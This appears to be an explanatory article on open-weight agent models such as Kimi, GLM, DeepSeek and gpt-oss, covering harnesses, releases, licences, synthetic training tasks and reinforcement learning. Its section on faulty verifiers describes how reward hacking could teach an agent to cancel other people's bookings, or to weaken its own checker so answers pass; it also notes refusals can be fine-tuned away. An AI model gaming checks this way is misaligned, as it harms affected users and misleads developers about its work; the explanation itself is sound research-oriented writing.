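# Open-weight models trained for agentic tool use since 2025

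## What open-weight agent models are and how they appeared

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Closed models, such as Claude and the GPT models behind ChatGPT, are available only through their developer's service or a licensed host. Since mid-2025, several developers, most of them Chinese, have released open-weight models trained to work as agents, which call tools, write and run code, and carry out tasks with many steps. The best-known families are Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI; GLM, from Zhipu AI (called Z.ai abroad); DeepSeek, from the lab of the same name; and Qwen, from Alibaba. OpenAI, which otherwise sells access to closed models, released the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025.

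### Weights, and what a download allows

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how the function behaves. Training adjusts them gradually over trillions of tokens of text, after which they stay fixed. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has those files has the model. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters and takes up 60.8 GiB, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Kimi K3, which Moonshot published a year later, is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026).

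Anyone with the files and a large enough computer can run the model without contacting its developer. They can also train it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), store its numbers in fewer bits so that it fits on smaller hardware (quantization), and share copies if the licence permits. The files do not include the training data or code. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully public OLMo models, reserves "open source" for releases that include both as well as the weights, so that others can replicate the work. Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen do not meet this definition, although Zhipu's reports use the phrase "open-source". Some releases come closer. NVIDIA, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

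Open-weight agents matter for safety mainly because nobody can revoke access to a copy that runs on someone else's machine, whereas the provider of a hosted model can close a user's account. OpenAI said that attackers could fine-tune its gpt-oss models to remove their refusals, and that the company would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access afterwards.

### How a language model becomes an agent

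A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called a harness runs it in a loop, where the model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

*GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), Zhipu's report on the model of that name, gives a small example of how a model and its harness work together. The harness first assembles a prompt. It contains a description of each available tool, here a function named get_weather that takes a city and an optional date, followed by a request in which the user gives the date as 26 June 2024 and asks for the next day's weather in Beijing and Shanghai. The model reasons briefly that it needs the function twice, then writes two tool calls in structured text that name the function and fill in its arguments,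 with the date given as 27 June. These calls are only text until the harness recognises them and runs the function. The harness adds the results to the conversation (sunny and 26 degrees in Beijing, overcast and 29 in Shanghai) and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which can then either answer the user or call another tool.

Coding agents use the same loop with stronger tools. In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model generates a shell command to print the file, the harness runs it and returns the contents, and the model then generates tool calls to edit the file. The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call. The main product is the changed files on the user's disk, and the closing message may be a single line.

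The model only writes requests, so the harness controls what the agent can do. It can refuse a command, require a person's approval, or run the command in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine. These limits cover only what the harness's developer built them to cover. Codex's sandbox, for example, covers its built-in shell tool, but tools that a user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. If an agent's owner removes every confirmation step, the harness becomes more permissive but the model stays the same.

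The exact form of a tool call matters because a harness cannot execute text that it cannot parse. Most systems write calls in JSON, where quotation marks and line breaks inside a value must be escaped with a backslash. A call containing fifty lines of code therefore needs many escapes, and the model can get any of them wrong. *GLM-4.5* replaces JSON with a format that puts tags around each argument, so that the model can write code as it would appear in a file.

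An open-weight model can run in a harness built for other models. Codex sends its requests to a configurable address, and Bolin confirms that any server with a compatible interface will work. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) likewise describes the program as not tied to a particular model. OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with the same interface. Z.ai went further and tested its GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, the harness of its competitor Anthropic, according to *GLM-5.3*, a review of the release by the Italian security firm noze. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can therefore use an agent program that its makers refined on closed models, instead of writing one from scratch.

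Matching a harness to a model still takes some care, because developers train each model on conversation history in a particular format. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss to delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Moonshot's instructions for K3, on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, require the harness to return every earlier message in full, including the reasoning. A harness that applies one model's rule to the other gives that model a history in a different format from the one it was trained on.

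### The context window

The model receives the entire record so far on each pass through the loop, because a language model keeps no memory between calls. The record has to fit into the context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including its own output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers, and printing one long file can add thousands of tokens to the record.

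Because the harness resends the whole record at every step, the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the harness has sent about 20 million tokens in all (1,000 + 2,000 + … + 200,000). To reduce the computation this requires, harnesses add only to the end of the record, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation on the unchanged beginning. Bolin explains that with this reuse, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the record's length rather than its square. Once the record outgrows the context window, the harness has to shorten it, usually by having it summarised.

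In mid-2025, open-weight agent models usually had a context window of 128,000 tokens, which holds roughly 95,000 English words. That is enough for a full-length novel, or for a modest software project with little room left to work on it. By the summer of 2026, the leading open-weight models had windows of about a million tokens.

### Mixture of experts

Nearly all of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, which lets them be very large while limiting the computation needed for each token. The developer splits most of the network's layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. In the larger gpt-oss model, every such layer has 128 experts. The router scores each expert, only the four with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted according to the scores. The word "expert" is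 a little misleading because nobody assigns the blocks a subject; how they divide the work is learned in training.

A model's size is therefore described by two figures, its total number of parameters and the number that are active in processing one token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active, under 4 percent, because its router picks 16 of 896 experts. The computation for each token depends on the active figure. The memory required depends on the total, since the next token may need any of the experts, so a model that needs only as much computation per token as a mid-sized one can still require a rack of expensive hardware.

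### Before mid-2025

People tried to build self-directed agents well before they had models suited to the work. At the end of March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free program that connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to web search, files and code execution. The user typed in a few goals, and the program prompted GPT-4 for a plan and a next command, executed the command, fed back the result and repeated the process. If the user turned off confirmation, it ran without human approval at each step. Codex runs essentially the same loop today. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, followed within days and had the model write, reorder and work through its own list of tasks. Both programs spread very fast.

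Early GPT-4 agents such as AutoGPT rarely finished anything substantial. A typical run searched the web, wrote some notes, searched for the same thing again and continued like this until the user stopped it. One cause was the short context window. The standard GPT-4 of spring 2023 took in about 8,000 tokens, so the record of what the agent had already tried soon dropped out of view, and the model would propose the same steps again. AutoGPT stored old results in a searchable database, but this helped only when the search returned the right one. The model also had to answer in a fixed format that it had not been trained to produce, and any stray sentence could break the parser.

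Training was the deeper problem. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, GPT-4 was trained to continue text and to answer people well in conversation, but was never rewarded for finishing a fifty-step task. Errors compound over that many steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, and one bad step ruins the task, it has about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of completing twenty steps. At 0.99 per step, the chance is 82 percent. This formula overstates the failure rate on real tasks, since an agent that notices a mistake can often repair it. But the 2023 systems were bad at noticing and repairing mistakes, and a model that has misread an error message tends to build on the misreading.

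Those demonstrations also depended on a closed model. The open-weight models of the time were much weaker. Meta's first LLaMA, released in February 2023, had a context window of about 2,000 tokens and no training in tool use. Lambert's timeline of key releases starts with LLaMA and continues through Llama 2, Llama 3 and the French company Mistral's models to DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. These models were mainly for conversation, for writing code on request, or for others to build on.

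DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, changed what people expected from a downloadable model. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and it learned to write long chains of reasoning before it answered. It came close to the best closed models on mathematics and logic, but it was a poor agent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the model could not use tools such as search engines or calculators and that its structured output was worse than that of existing models. On software engineering tests, it barely improved on DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. DeepSeek said it had not applied reinforcement learning to these tasks at scale because checking each attempt took too long.

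Each of these weaknesses directly limits R1 as an agent, because tool calls are structured text and agents are used most for software engineering. R1 could reason at length about a problem, but it had not been trained to gather information with tools. Its developers expected to fix its tool use in the next version because they thought practice environments for it were not hard to build.

### The releases since July 2025

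Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 without training it in long reasoning. It had instead fine-tuned the model on a large collection of tool-use examples, according to *Born To Be Agentic*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. GLM-4.5 followed the same month and could switch between a thinking mode for hard problems and agent tasks and a direct mode for quick replies. Alibaba also released Qwen3-Coder in July, and gpt-oss came out on 5 August. *GLM-4.5, an Open, Agentic Contender*, from the same newsletter, remarked that the best open model for agents was changing from week to week.

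By the end of 2025, open-weight models had combined reasoning with tool use. Moonshot released K2 Thinking in November, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2* (2025) page lists it with the earlier versions. In December, DeepSeek released a model trained to reason and call tools within a single attempt at a task, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the method. All the later models in the table below reason and act in the same run.

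| Model | Weights published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Context window (tokens) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 128,000 | modified MIT |
| Qwen3-Coder (largest version) | July 2025 | 480 billion | 35 billion | 256,000 | Apache 2.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 128,000 | MIT |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 131,072 | Apache 2.0 |
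| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 131,072 | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | October 2025 | 230 billion | 10 billion | about 200,000 | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 128,000 | MIT |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 256,000 | modified MIT |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 200,000 | MIT |
| Kimi K2.6 | spring 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 256,000 | modified MIT |
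| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 23 April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 1 million | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (preview) | April 2026 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 1 million | MIT |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 1 million | MIT |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,048,576 | Kimi K3 License |
| GLM-5.3 | 25 August 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 1 million | own licence, close to MIT |
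| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | about 1 million | not stated in press reports |

The sizes are approximate because developers count parameters differently. The GLM-4.5 figure, for instance, leaves out the parameters that turn words into numbers and back. For GLM-5.3, noze read 753.3 billion parameters from the published files, while *GLM-5.3 vs GLM-5.3-Flash* (Laurent, 2026) gives 744 billion. DeepSeek listed V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion at its preview in April, but SemiAnalysis found 1.7 trillion on the model card of the final version in August. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page, the final version has an additional module that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up output, and this module may account for the difference.

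Between K2 and K3, released a little over a year apart, Moonshot's largest open model grew nearly threefold in total parameters and more than threefold in active ones. Context windows grew about eightfold. DeepSeek presented the longer window in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) as a step towards multi-stage tasks, and Zhipu had earlier given the same reason in *GLM-5* (2026) for extending its window to 200,000 tokens. Growth in size does not explain all of the progress. GLM-5.3 reuses the base model of GLM-5.2, and Laurent attributes its improvement to longer training after that base was finished. K3.1 Pro has the same dimensions as K3, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) attributes the new version to more reinforcement learning on coding, financial research and long-running agent tasks.

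For years the open-weight models that people talked about were nearly always Meta's Llamas, but by February 2026 they were all Chinese (Lambert, 2026, *Open models in perpetual catch-up*). Western developers released large open-weight models again late that year, including Mistral's Large 4 in October (The Next Web, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*) and Amazon's Ergo on 1 December (The Rundown AI, 2026, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*).

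### Where the openness is partial

The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let anyone use, change and sell a model as long as they keep the licence notice. Moonshot's K2 licence adds one condition to the MIT text: a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must show the name "Kimi K2" on its interface. *Born To Be Agentic* presents those thresholds as a ceiling on commercial use, but the clause Willison quotes only requires products above them to show the name. The K2.5 licence had the same clause with that model's name.

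Moonshot made its terms stricter with K3. A company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, passes 20 million dollars over twelve months. Z.ai introduced a much milder restriction a month later. It had released GLM-5.2 under plain MIT with "no regional limits", according to the model card quoted by SemiAnalysis. The GLM-5.3 licence requires hosting businesses with more than 10 billion dollars in revenue to first pass a security review whose scope Z.ai decides. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash stayed under MIT, as did DeepSeek's models. Google loosened its terms, moving its Gemma models from custom terms to Apache 2.0.

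These clauses protect the developers' income from large hosting companies. They hardly affect a person or firm that runs a model for its own work, and noze concludes that the GLM-5.3 licence is in effect the same as MIT for any European company of normal size. Lambert adds that courts have tested little of this, and that the rules on displaying a model's name have largely not taken hold. A licence is a contract, so a developer can sue a business that breaks it, if the business can be found, but cannot switch off a copy of the model.

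Developers also decide model by model whether to release the weights. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing the weights (Bloomberg, 2026, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*). Other developers release weights after a delay. Moonshot opened its paid K3 service on 16 July 2026 and promised on its Kimi site to release the weights by 27 July, which it did. The wait for GLM-5.3's weights was also eleven days. A developer can withhold its next model, but it cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded.

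Training data remains the least open part of these models. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without naming their sources. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss data as trillions of tokens of text, focused on science, coding and general knowledge, from which it filtered hazardous material. Zhipu lists types of sources for GLM-4.5, such as web pages, books, papers and code repositories, and explains how it ranked them by quality, but it did not publish the data. Outsiders therefore cannot directly check whether the training text included tasks from a public benchmark, or search it for passages planted to make the model misbehave in response to a trigger. Developers have written far more openly about their methods, and several of their reports describe step by step how they produced the practice tasks used to train these models to use tools.

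## How practice tasks for tool use are made

An agent has to learn the work that leads to a result, but most text on the web records only the result. A public code repository, for example, holds the finished fix for a bug and perhaps a short discussion, but not the commands the programmer ran to find the cause, or their output. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an agent model called ROME, describes open-source material as too sparse and noisy to train capable programming agents at scale. Eleven months later, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open-source models, still gives the scarcity of real agent data as its reason for generating more.

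Some web pages describe procedures, and *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) presents a way to turn such text into conversations with tool calls. Models trained on these conversations improved on benchmarks. But a model still has to write the calls and their results, so this method also produces synthetic data.

Developers build practice environments that they can reset, because training needs many attempts at the same task from the same starting point. An agent that cancels a real booking changes that starting point. Live services would give authentic results, but Moonshot rejected them as the main source of practice for K2 because of cost, complexity, privacy and limited access, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) add in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that nobody can reproduce a real setting exactly.

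### A small example

A practice task needs a request, an environment with tools, and a verifier that checks whether the attempt succeeded. The following invented task uses the booking system of a five-room guesthouse.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| find_booking(guest) | returns the booking number, room, nights and total price |
| list_free_rooms(nights) | returns the free rooms and their prices |
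| get_room(room) | returns the room's features, such as step-free access |
| change_booking(number, room) | moves a booking to another room, if that room is free |
| cancel_booking(number) | deletes a booking |

Ms Okafor has booked room 4, which has stairs, for three nights at 80 euros a night. The request is to move her to a step-free room for the same nights, for at most 20 euros more in total. Rooms 2, 3 and 5 are available. Room 2 is step-free but costs 45 euros more, and room 3 has stairs. Room 5 is step-free and costs 15 euros more, so it is the right answer. Room 1 is step-free and costs the same as room 4, but another guest has booked it.

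The verifier compares the database before and after the attempt:

```python
def verify(before, after):
    old = before.bookings["B17"]      # Ms Okafor's booking
    new = after.bookings["B17"]
    return (
        new.guest == old.guest
        and new.nights == old.nights
        and after.rooms[new.room].step_free
        and new.total <= old.total + 20
        and after.all_except("B17") == before.all_except("B17")
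    )
```

The check does not depend on the order of the calls or the wording of the agent's last message, so any sensible series of calls that moves the booking to room 5 passes. The agent still needs several steps, because change_booking requires the number that find_booking returns. The pipeline in *K2-Horizon* records such links between tools in a graph and generates each task as a path through it, so no task requires a tool that does not exist.

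### Moonshot's pipeline for Kimi K2

Moonshot began by collecting more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all described in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting tools to models. It then had language models invent more than 20,000 others by dividing broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, into specific applications and creating tools for each one. At this stage a tool is only a specification of what a function takes in, does and returns, so it does not need a working program behind it.

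Next, Moonshot generated thousands of agents by combining different sets of tools with different system prompts, the standing instructions that define a model's role. It then generated tasks for each agent, ranging from simple to complex. Each task had a rubric that listed success criteria, expected patterns of tool use and points to check along the way.

Language models then acted out the tasks, one as a user with a given personality and style of speaking, and another as the agent. A tool simulator answered the agent's calls. It tracked the effects of earlier calls, so a seat the agent had reserved stayed reserved, and deliberately produced some partial failures and unusual cases. Finally, a judging model compared each trajectory with the rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that met the success criteria.

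This filtering lets a developer get good examples from an unreliable agent. If the agent succeeds a fifth of the time, five attempts at each task yield one usable example on average, and the failures waste only computing time. The pipeline produced tens of thousands of examples. Moonshot used them for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce recorded attempts.

For software work, the company ran code in real sandboxes instead of relying on simulated tools. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* attributes this choice to the limited fidelity of simulations. The company ran more than 10,000 sandboxes at a time and measured success by objective results, such as the share of tests that passed.

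### DeepSeek's generated environments

DeepSeek used real tools where it could, and elsewhere had an agent write the environment as code. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists about 85,000 tasks for reinforcement learning:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real | generated |
| Software engineering | 24,667 | real | extracted from the internet |
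| Problems solved by running code | 5,908 | real | extracted from the internet |
| General tool use | 4,417 | generated | generated |

DeepSeek took none of the prompts from real user conversations. For the search tasks, one agent explored an obscure subject on the web and wrote a question with its answer. Several differently configured agents then tried the question, and another agent checked all the answers. DeepSeek removed the easy questions by keeping only those where the original answer was correct and all the attempts were wrong.

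The 4,417 general tasks are spread over 1,827 generated environments. An agent builds each environment from a given category, such as planning a trip, using a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It collects data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes functions that serve as the tools. It then writes a simple task and two Python programs, one that solves the task and one that checks the solution. The solving program may use only the tools and ordinary calculation and cannot read the database directly, which ensures that the task can be solved with the tools. The agent then makes the task harder in rounds, updating both programs and adding tools when needed.

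DeepSeek wanted tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. In its published example, a traveller wants a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, with spending limits on the second day that depend on the price of the hotel. If a city has 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 10 attractions, a single day with two different restaurants allows 38,000 combinations, but checking a finished plan takes only a few database lookups.

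In the last filtering step, DeepSeek had its model attempt each task 100 times and discarded the tasks the model never solved. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50, the earlier model V3.2-Exp solved 12 percent on the first attempt, and GPT-5, the best closed model tested, solved 62 percent.

DeepSeek also tested whether this practice transfers to new tools. It took a version of V3.2 that had received only supervised fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning on the generated general tasks alone. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were absent from its training. V3.2-Exp, whose practice tasks covered only code and search, did no better on these benchmarks than the fine-tuned starting version. This is good evidence that practice with varied tools improves tool use in ways that practice on code and search does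 not, although V3.2-Exp is a separate release and may differ in other ways.

### Coding tasks from repositories

Software is the only field where most of a practice task already exists on the web. On GitHub, users report bugs in "issues", and programmers propose fixes in "pull requests". A good pull request often includes new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. The issue can therefore serve as the request, the old code as the environment and the tests as the verifier.

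DeepSeek collected millions of such pairs and used rules and language models to select those with a clear issue, a related fix and usable tests. Getting old code to run is the laborious part, because each project depends on particular versions of other software. DeepSeek had an agent install this software and run the tests, first without the programmer's fix and then with it. A task qualified only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail. This produced tens of thousands of working environments in languages including Python, Java, C++ and Go. During training, the agent gets the issue and the old code, and the tests are then run on its edited version.

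Moonshot built its software tasks from pull requests and issues in the same way. The advantage of these tasks is that they come from problems real people had, and real software responds to the agent's commands. But they cover only work that someone has already done in public, with tests.

### Training small models in simulated worlds

Developers of the large models have not released their generated tasks, so outsiders cannot test which parts of a pipeline matter. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an open pipeline, SynthAgent, and used it to train models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The pipeline produced 15,096 tasks, each with its own set of about four invented tools. A larger open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the tasks from descriptions of people, such as an engineer with a failing database.

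SynthAgent deliberately leaves information out of the request so that the agent has to ask for it. A first draft of a task may spell out every step, in which case the agent only has to follow instructions and every attempt looks the same. SynthAgent rewrites the draft as a vague complaint and moves the details to a note that only the simulated user can see. In one example, the agent must produce a family newsletter for an elderly person, and it must confirm that a voice message lasts no more than 90 seconds before transcribing it.

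A 30-billion-parameter model simulates both the user and the tools. If it gave different answers to the same call, two identical actions could receive different rewards, and training would become unstable. The simulator therefore keeps a list of earlier calls and answers for each task, about 30 entries on average, and repeats the old answer when a call recurs. A judging model determines the reward by checking the attempt against a rubric. The reward is zero if the attempt includes a forbidden action. Otherwise, it is the average of the fraction of subgoals achieved and the fraction of necessary questions asked.

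The researchers tested the models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9 and the 14-billion model 46.3, against 36.0 for Alibaba's unmodified Qwen3-32B and 49.7 for its unmodified Qwen3-235B. Alibaba had already used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B on generated tool-use data. Leaving information out of the practice tasks was essential. When the 8-billion model trained on fully spelled-out tasks instead, its success rate on the shop tasks fell from 57.2 to 35.3 percent, slightly below the 38.2 percent it reached without any tool-use tasks.

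The comparison with Qwen3-32B is open to doubt. Lyu and colleagues ran that model with reasoning switched off, and its three τ²-bench scores average 31.6. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 44.9 for the same model on that benchmark, slightly above the 43.3 of the 8-billion-parameter SynthAgent model. The small models' gains over their own starting points are probably too large to be explained by such differences in test conditions.

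### Which practice data is worth buying

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for more environments, more tasks, or more attempts at existing tasks. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value of each by varying one while holding the other two fixed. They expressed failure as a loss L, the negative logarithm of the success rate, and fitted the formula

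L = L∞ + K · D^(−α)

where D is the amount of one kind of data, L∞ is the loss that no amount of it would remove, and K is a constant. A larger α means that the removable loss shrinks faster. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore removes about 25 percent of the removable loss, while doubling the tasks removes 16 percent and doubling the attempts 7 percent. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and subject that the researchers tried. When there were few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect.

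The value of a new environment depends heavily on what is new about it. Changing only the content, such as the guesthouse's guests and prices, gave an α of just 0.07. Changing the tools, the data format or the verifier within the same application gave 0.28, about the same as adding tasks. A new "world", such as a different repository, app or website, gave 0.44. In one experiment on software tasks, spreading 64 environments over eight repositories instead of one raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0 to 26.1 percent.

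The study also mixed real and generated data to measure how much generated data can be used before performance drops. Success fell 5 percent below that of training on real data alone only when generated environments outnumbered real ones by about nine to one. The ratio was 3.4 to one for tasks and 1.4 to one for trajectories. He and colleagues attribute the difference to outside checks. An environment written as code has to run, which exposes many of its errors, whereas a trajectory sampled from the model reproduces the model's own tendencies.

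This advice also depends on price. The generation methods tested cost about 4.10 dollars per environment, 18 cents per task and 2 cents per trajectory. At these prices, new tasks are usually better value than variations on an existing environment. Entirely new environments are better value still if they cost less than roughly 40 dollars each, but a repository with working tests probably costs more than that. With the same computing budget, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 51.3 percent when trained on the recommended mix and 42.9 percent when nearly all of the budget went into repeated attempts.

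These experiments used models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers say the recipe still needs testing on frontier models. DeepSeek's choice of only 2.4 tasks per generated environment is at least consistent with it. Huang and colleagues question whether the number of settings is the right measure. Looking up a passenger's number to find a flight and looking up a customer's number to find an order are different scenarios, but they exercise the same skill. Their method sorts recorded tool use into 100 behaviours, such as recovering from an error, and generates more tasks for the behaviours at which the model fails most. With 100 environments and just over 9,000 trajectories for fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 40.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for the best rival of that size.

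### Tools that behave too well

A language model that simulates a tool tends to return the result the call was meant to get, even when a real tool would fail. In the newsletter example in Lyu and colleagues, the simulated user gave a placeholder web address for the voice message, where no recording exists. A real transcription service would have returned an error, but the simulated one returned a memory about planting marigolds, with a confidence score of 0.96. Another simulated tool described a photograph that did not exist either. An agent trained this way gets little practice with dead links, expired passwords or services that return many pages of irrelevant text.

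Lyu and colleagues found that replacing a 30-billion-parameter simulator with a 235-billion-parameter one did not improve the trained model, and concluded that simulating a tool is easy. However, both simulators might be too helpful in the same way, and the benchmarks are also artificial environments. Moonshot's deliberate failures address part of the problem, but they are limited to failures that its simulator can generate. For one data set, K2-Horizon keeps only tools on servers that an agent can reach and that return real data. Environments written as code at least reject a booking number that is not in the database. Researchers can check whether an environment functions correctly, but Li and colleagues find far less work on whether it resembles the real system.

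### Verifiers that are wrong

A verifier can reject good work or accept bad work. Suppose the developer of the guesthouse task forgets the last condition, which protects the other bookings. An agent could then cancel the stranger's booking of room 1, move Ms Okafor there at no extra cost, and pass. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the verifier accepts, so this mistake would teach the model to cancel other people's bookings.

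DeepSeek's procedure allows such errors. When the solving program's answer fails the check, the agent may change either program until the answer passes, so it can make the answer pass by weakening the verifier. If the agent misunderstood the task, both programs can contain the same misunderstanding. Discarding tasks that the model never solves removes many impossibly strict verifiers but doesn't filter out lenient ones, which are easier to pass.

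Even the published trip-planning request is ambiguous. It sets one rule for hotels costing 500 to 800 yuan and another for those costing 200 to 500, so a hotel at exactly 500 yuan falls under both, and one below 200 falls under neither. The verifier has to apply one interpretation, which the agent cannot see.

Tests from real repositories have a related weakness. Programmers write them to confirm a particular fix, so they may reject a different fix that works, or miss damage in code that no test covers. Rubrics can cover work that code cannot check, but the scores depend on the judging model. Lyu and colleagues showed that their judge gave increasingly consistent scores when it marked the same attempts repeatedly. Consistent scores are useful for training, but they can still be wrong.

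### Imitating closed models

A developer can also skip much of this work by recording how a stronger model solves the tasks and training on the recordings. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Some researchers do this openly. *Agent-R²* (2026), for instance, names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the model that solved its generated office tasks.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai company MiniMax of illicitly distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic considers distillation generally legitimate and says that leading labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own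 models. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, a summary of the accusation, attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's exchanges reportedly concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

The US government joined in that July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In September, Anthropic further accused Chinese labs of diverting their own customers' prompts to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own (Free Press Journal, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*).

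The accused companies do not appear to have answered publicly. China rejected the July allegation and said its AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who pointed to the lack of evidence. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

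The figures come from Anthropic, and the Chinese labs have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those exchanges, if any, were used to train a model. The alleged volume would be enough to matter for fine-tuning. If a trajectory takes 20 exchanges, 3.4 million exchanges would make 170,000 trajectories, while DeepSeek's 150,000 would make only 7,500. For comparison, Moonshot generated tens of thousands of trajectories for K2's tool training. *Born To Be Agentic* notes that Moonshot never identified the models that played the users and agents in that data.

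Copied trajectories also have limits as training material, whoever produced them, because they show a student model the teacher's route through a task but not what to do after the student's own mistakes. Lyu and colleagues found that, with the same amount of data, their small model gained much less from imitating the trajectories of Qwen3-235B than from attempting the tasks itself and receiving rewards.

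## How reinforcement learning trains multi-step work

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it as an agent in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce recorded trajectories. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The first stage alone can greatly improve a model. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on data that included about 66,000 recorded software repairs. The model then resolved 38.2 percent of the 500 real GitHub issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Alibaba's own finished version of the same model, Qwen3-8B, resolved fewer than 10 percent.

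### What imitation leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each recorded token, given everything before it in the recording. Recordings of a stronger model do not prepare the student model for its own mistakes. Once the student has edited the wrong file or misread an error message, the conversation no longer resembles the recordings, and the next step is more likely to go wrong too. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two related weaknesses. Fine-tuned agents explore few alternatives and so stick to poor actions, and they tend to memorise trajectories.

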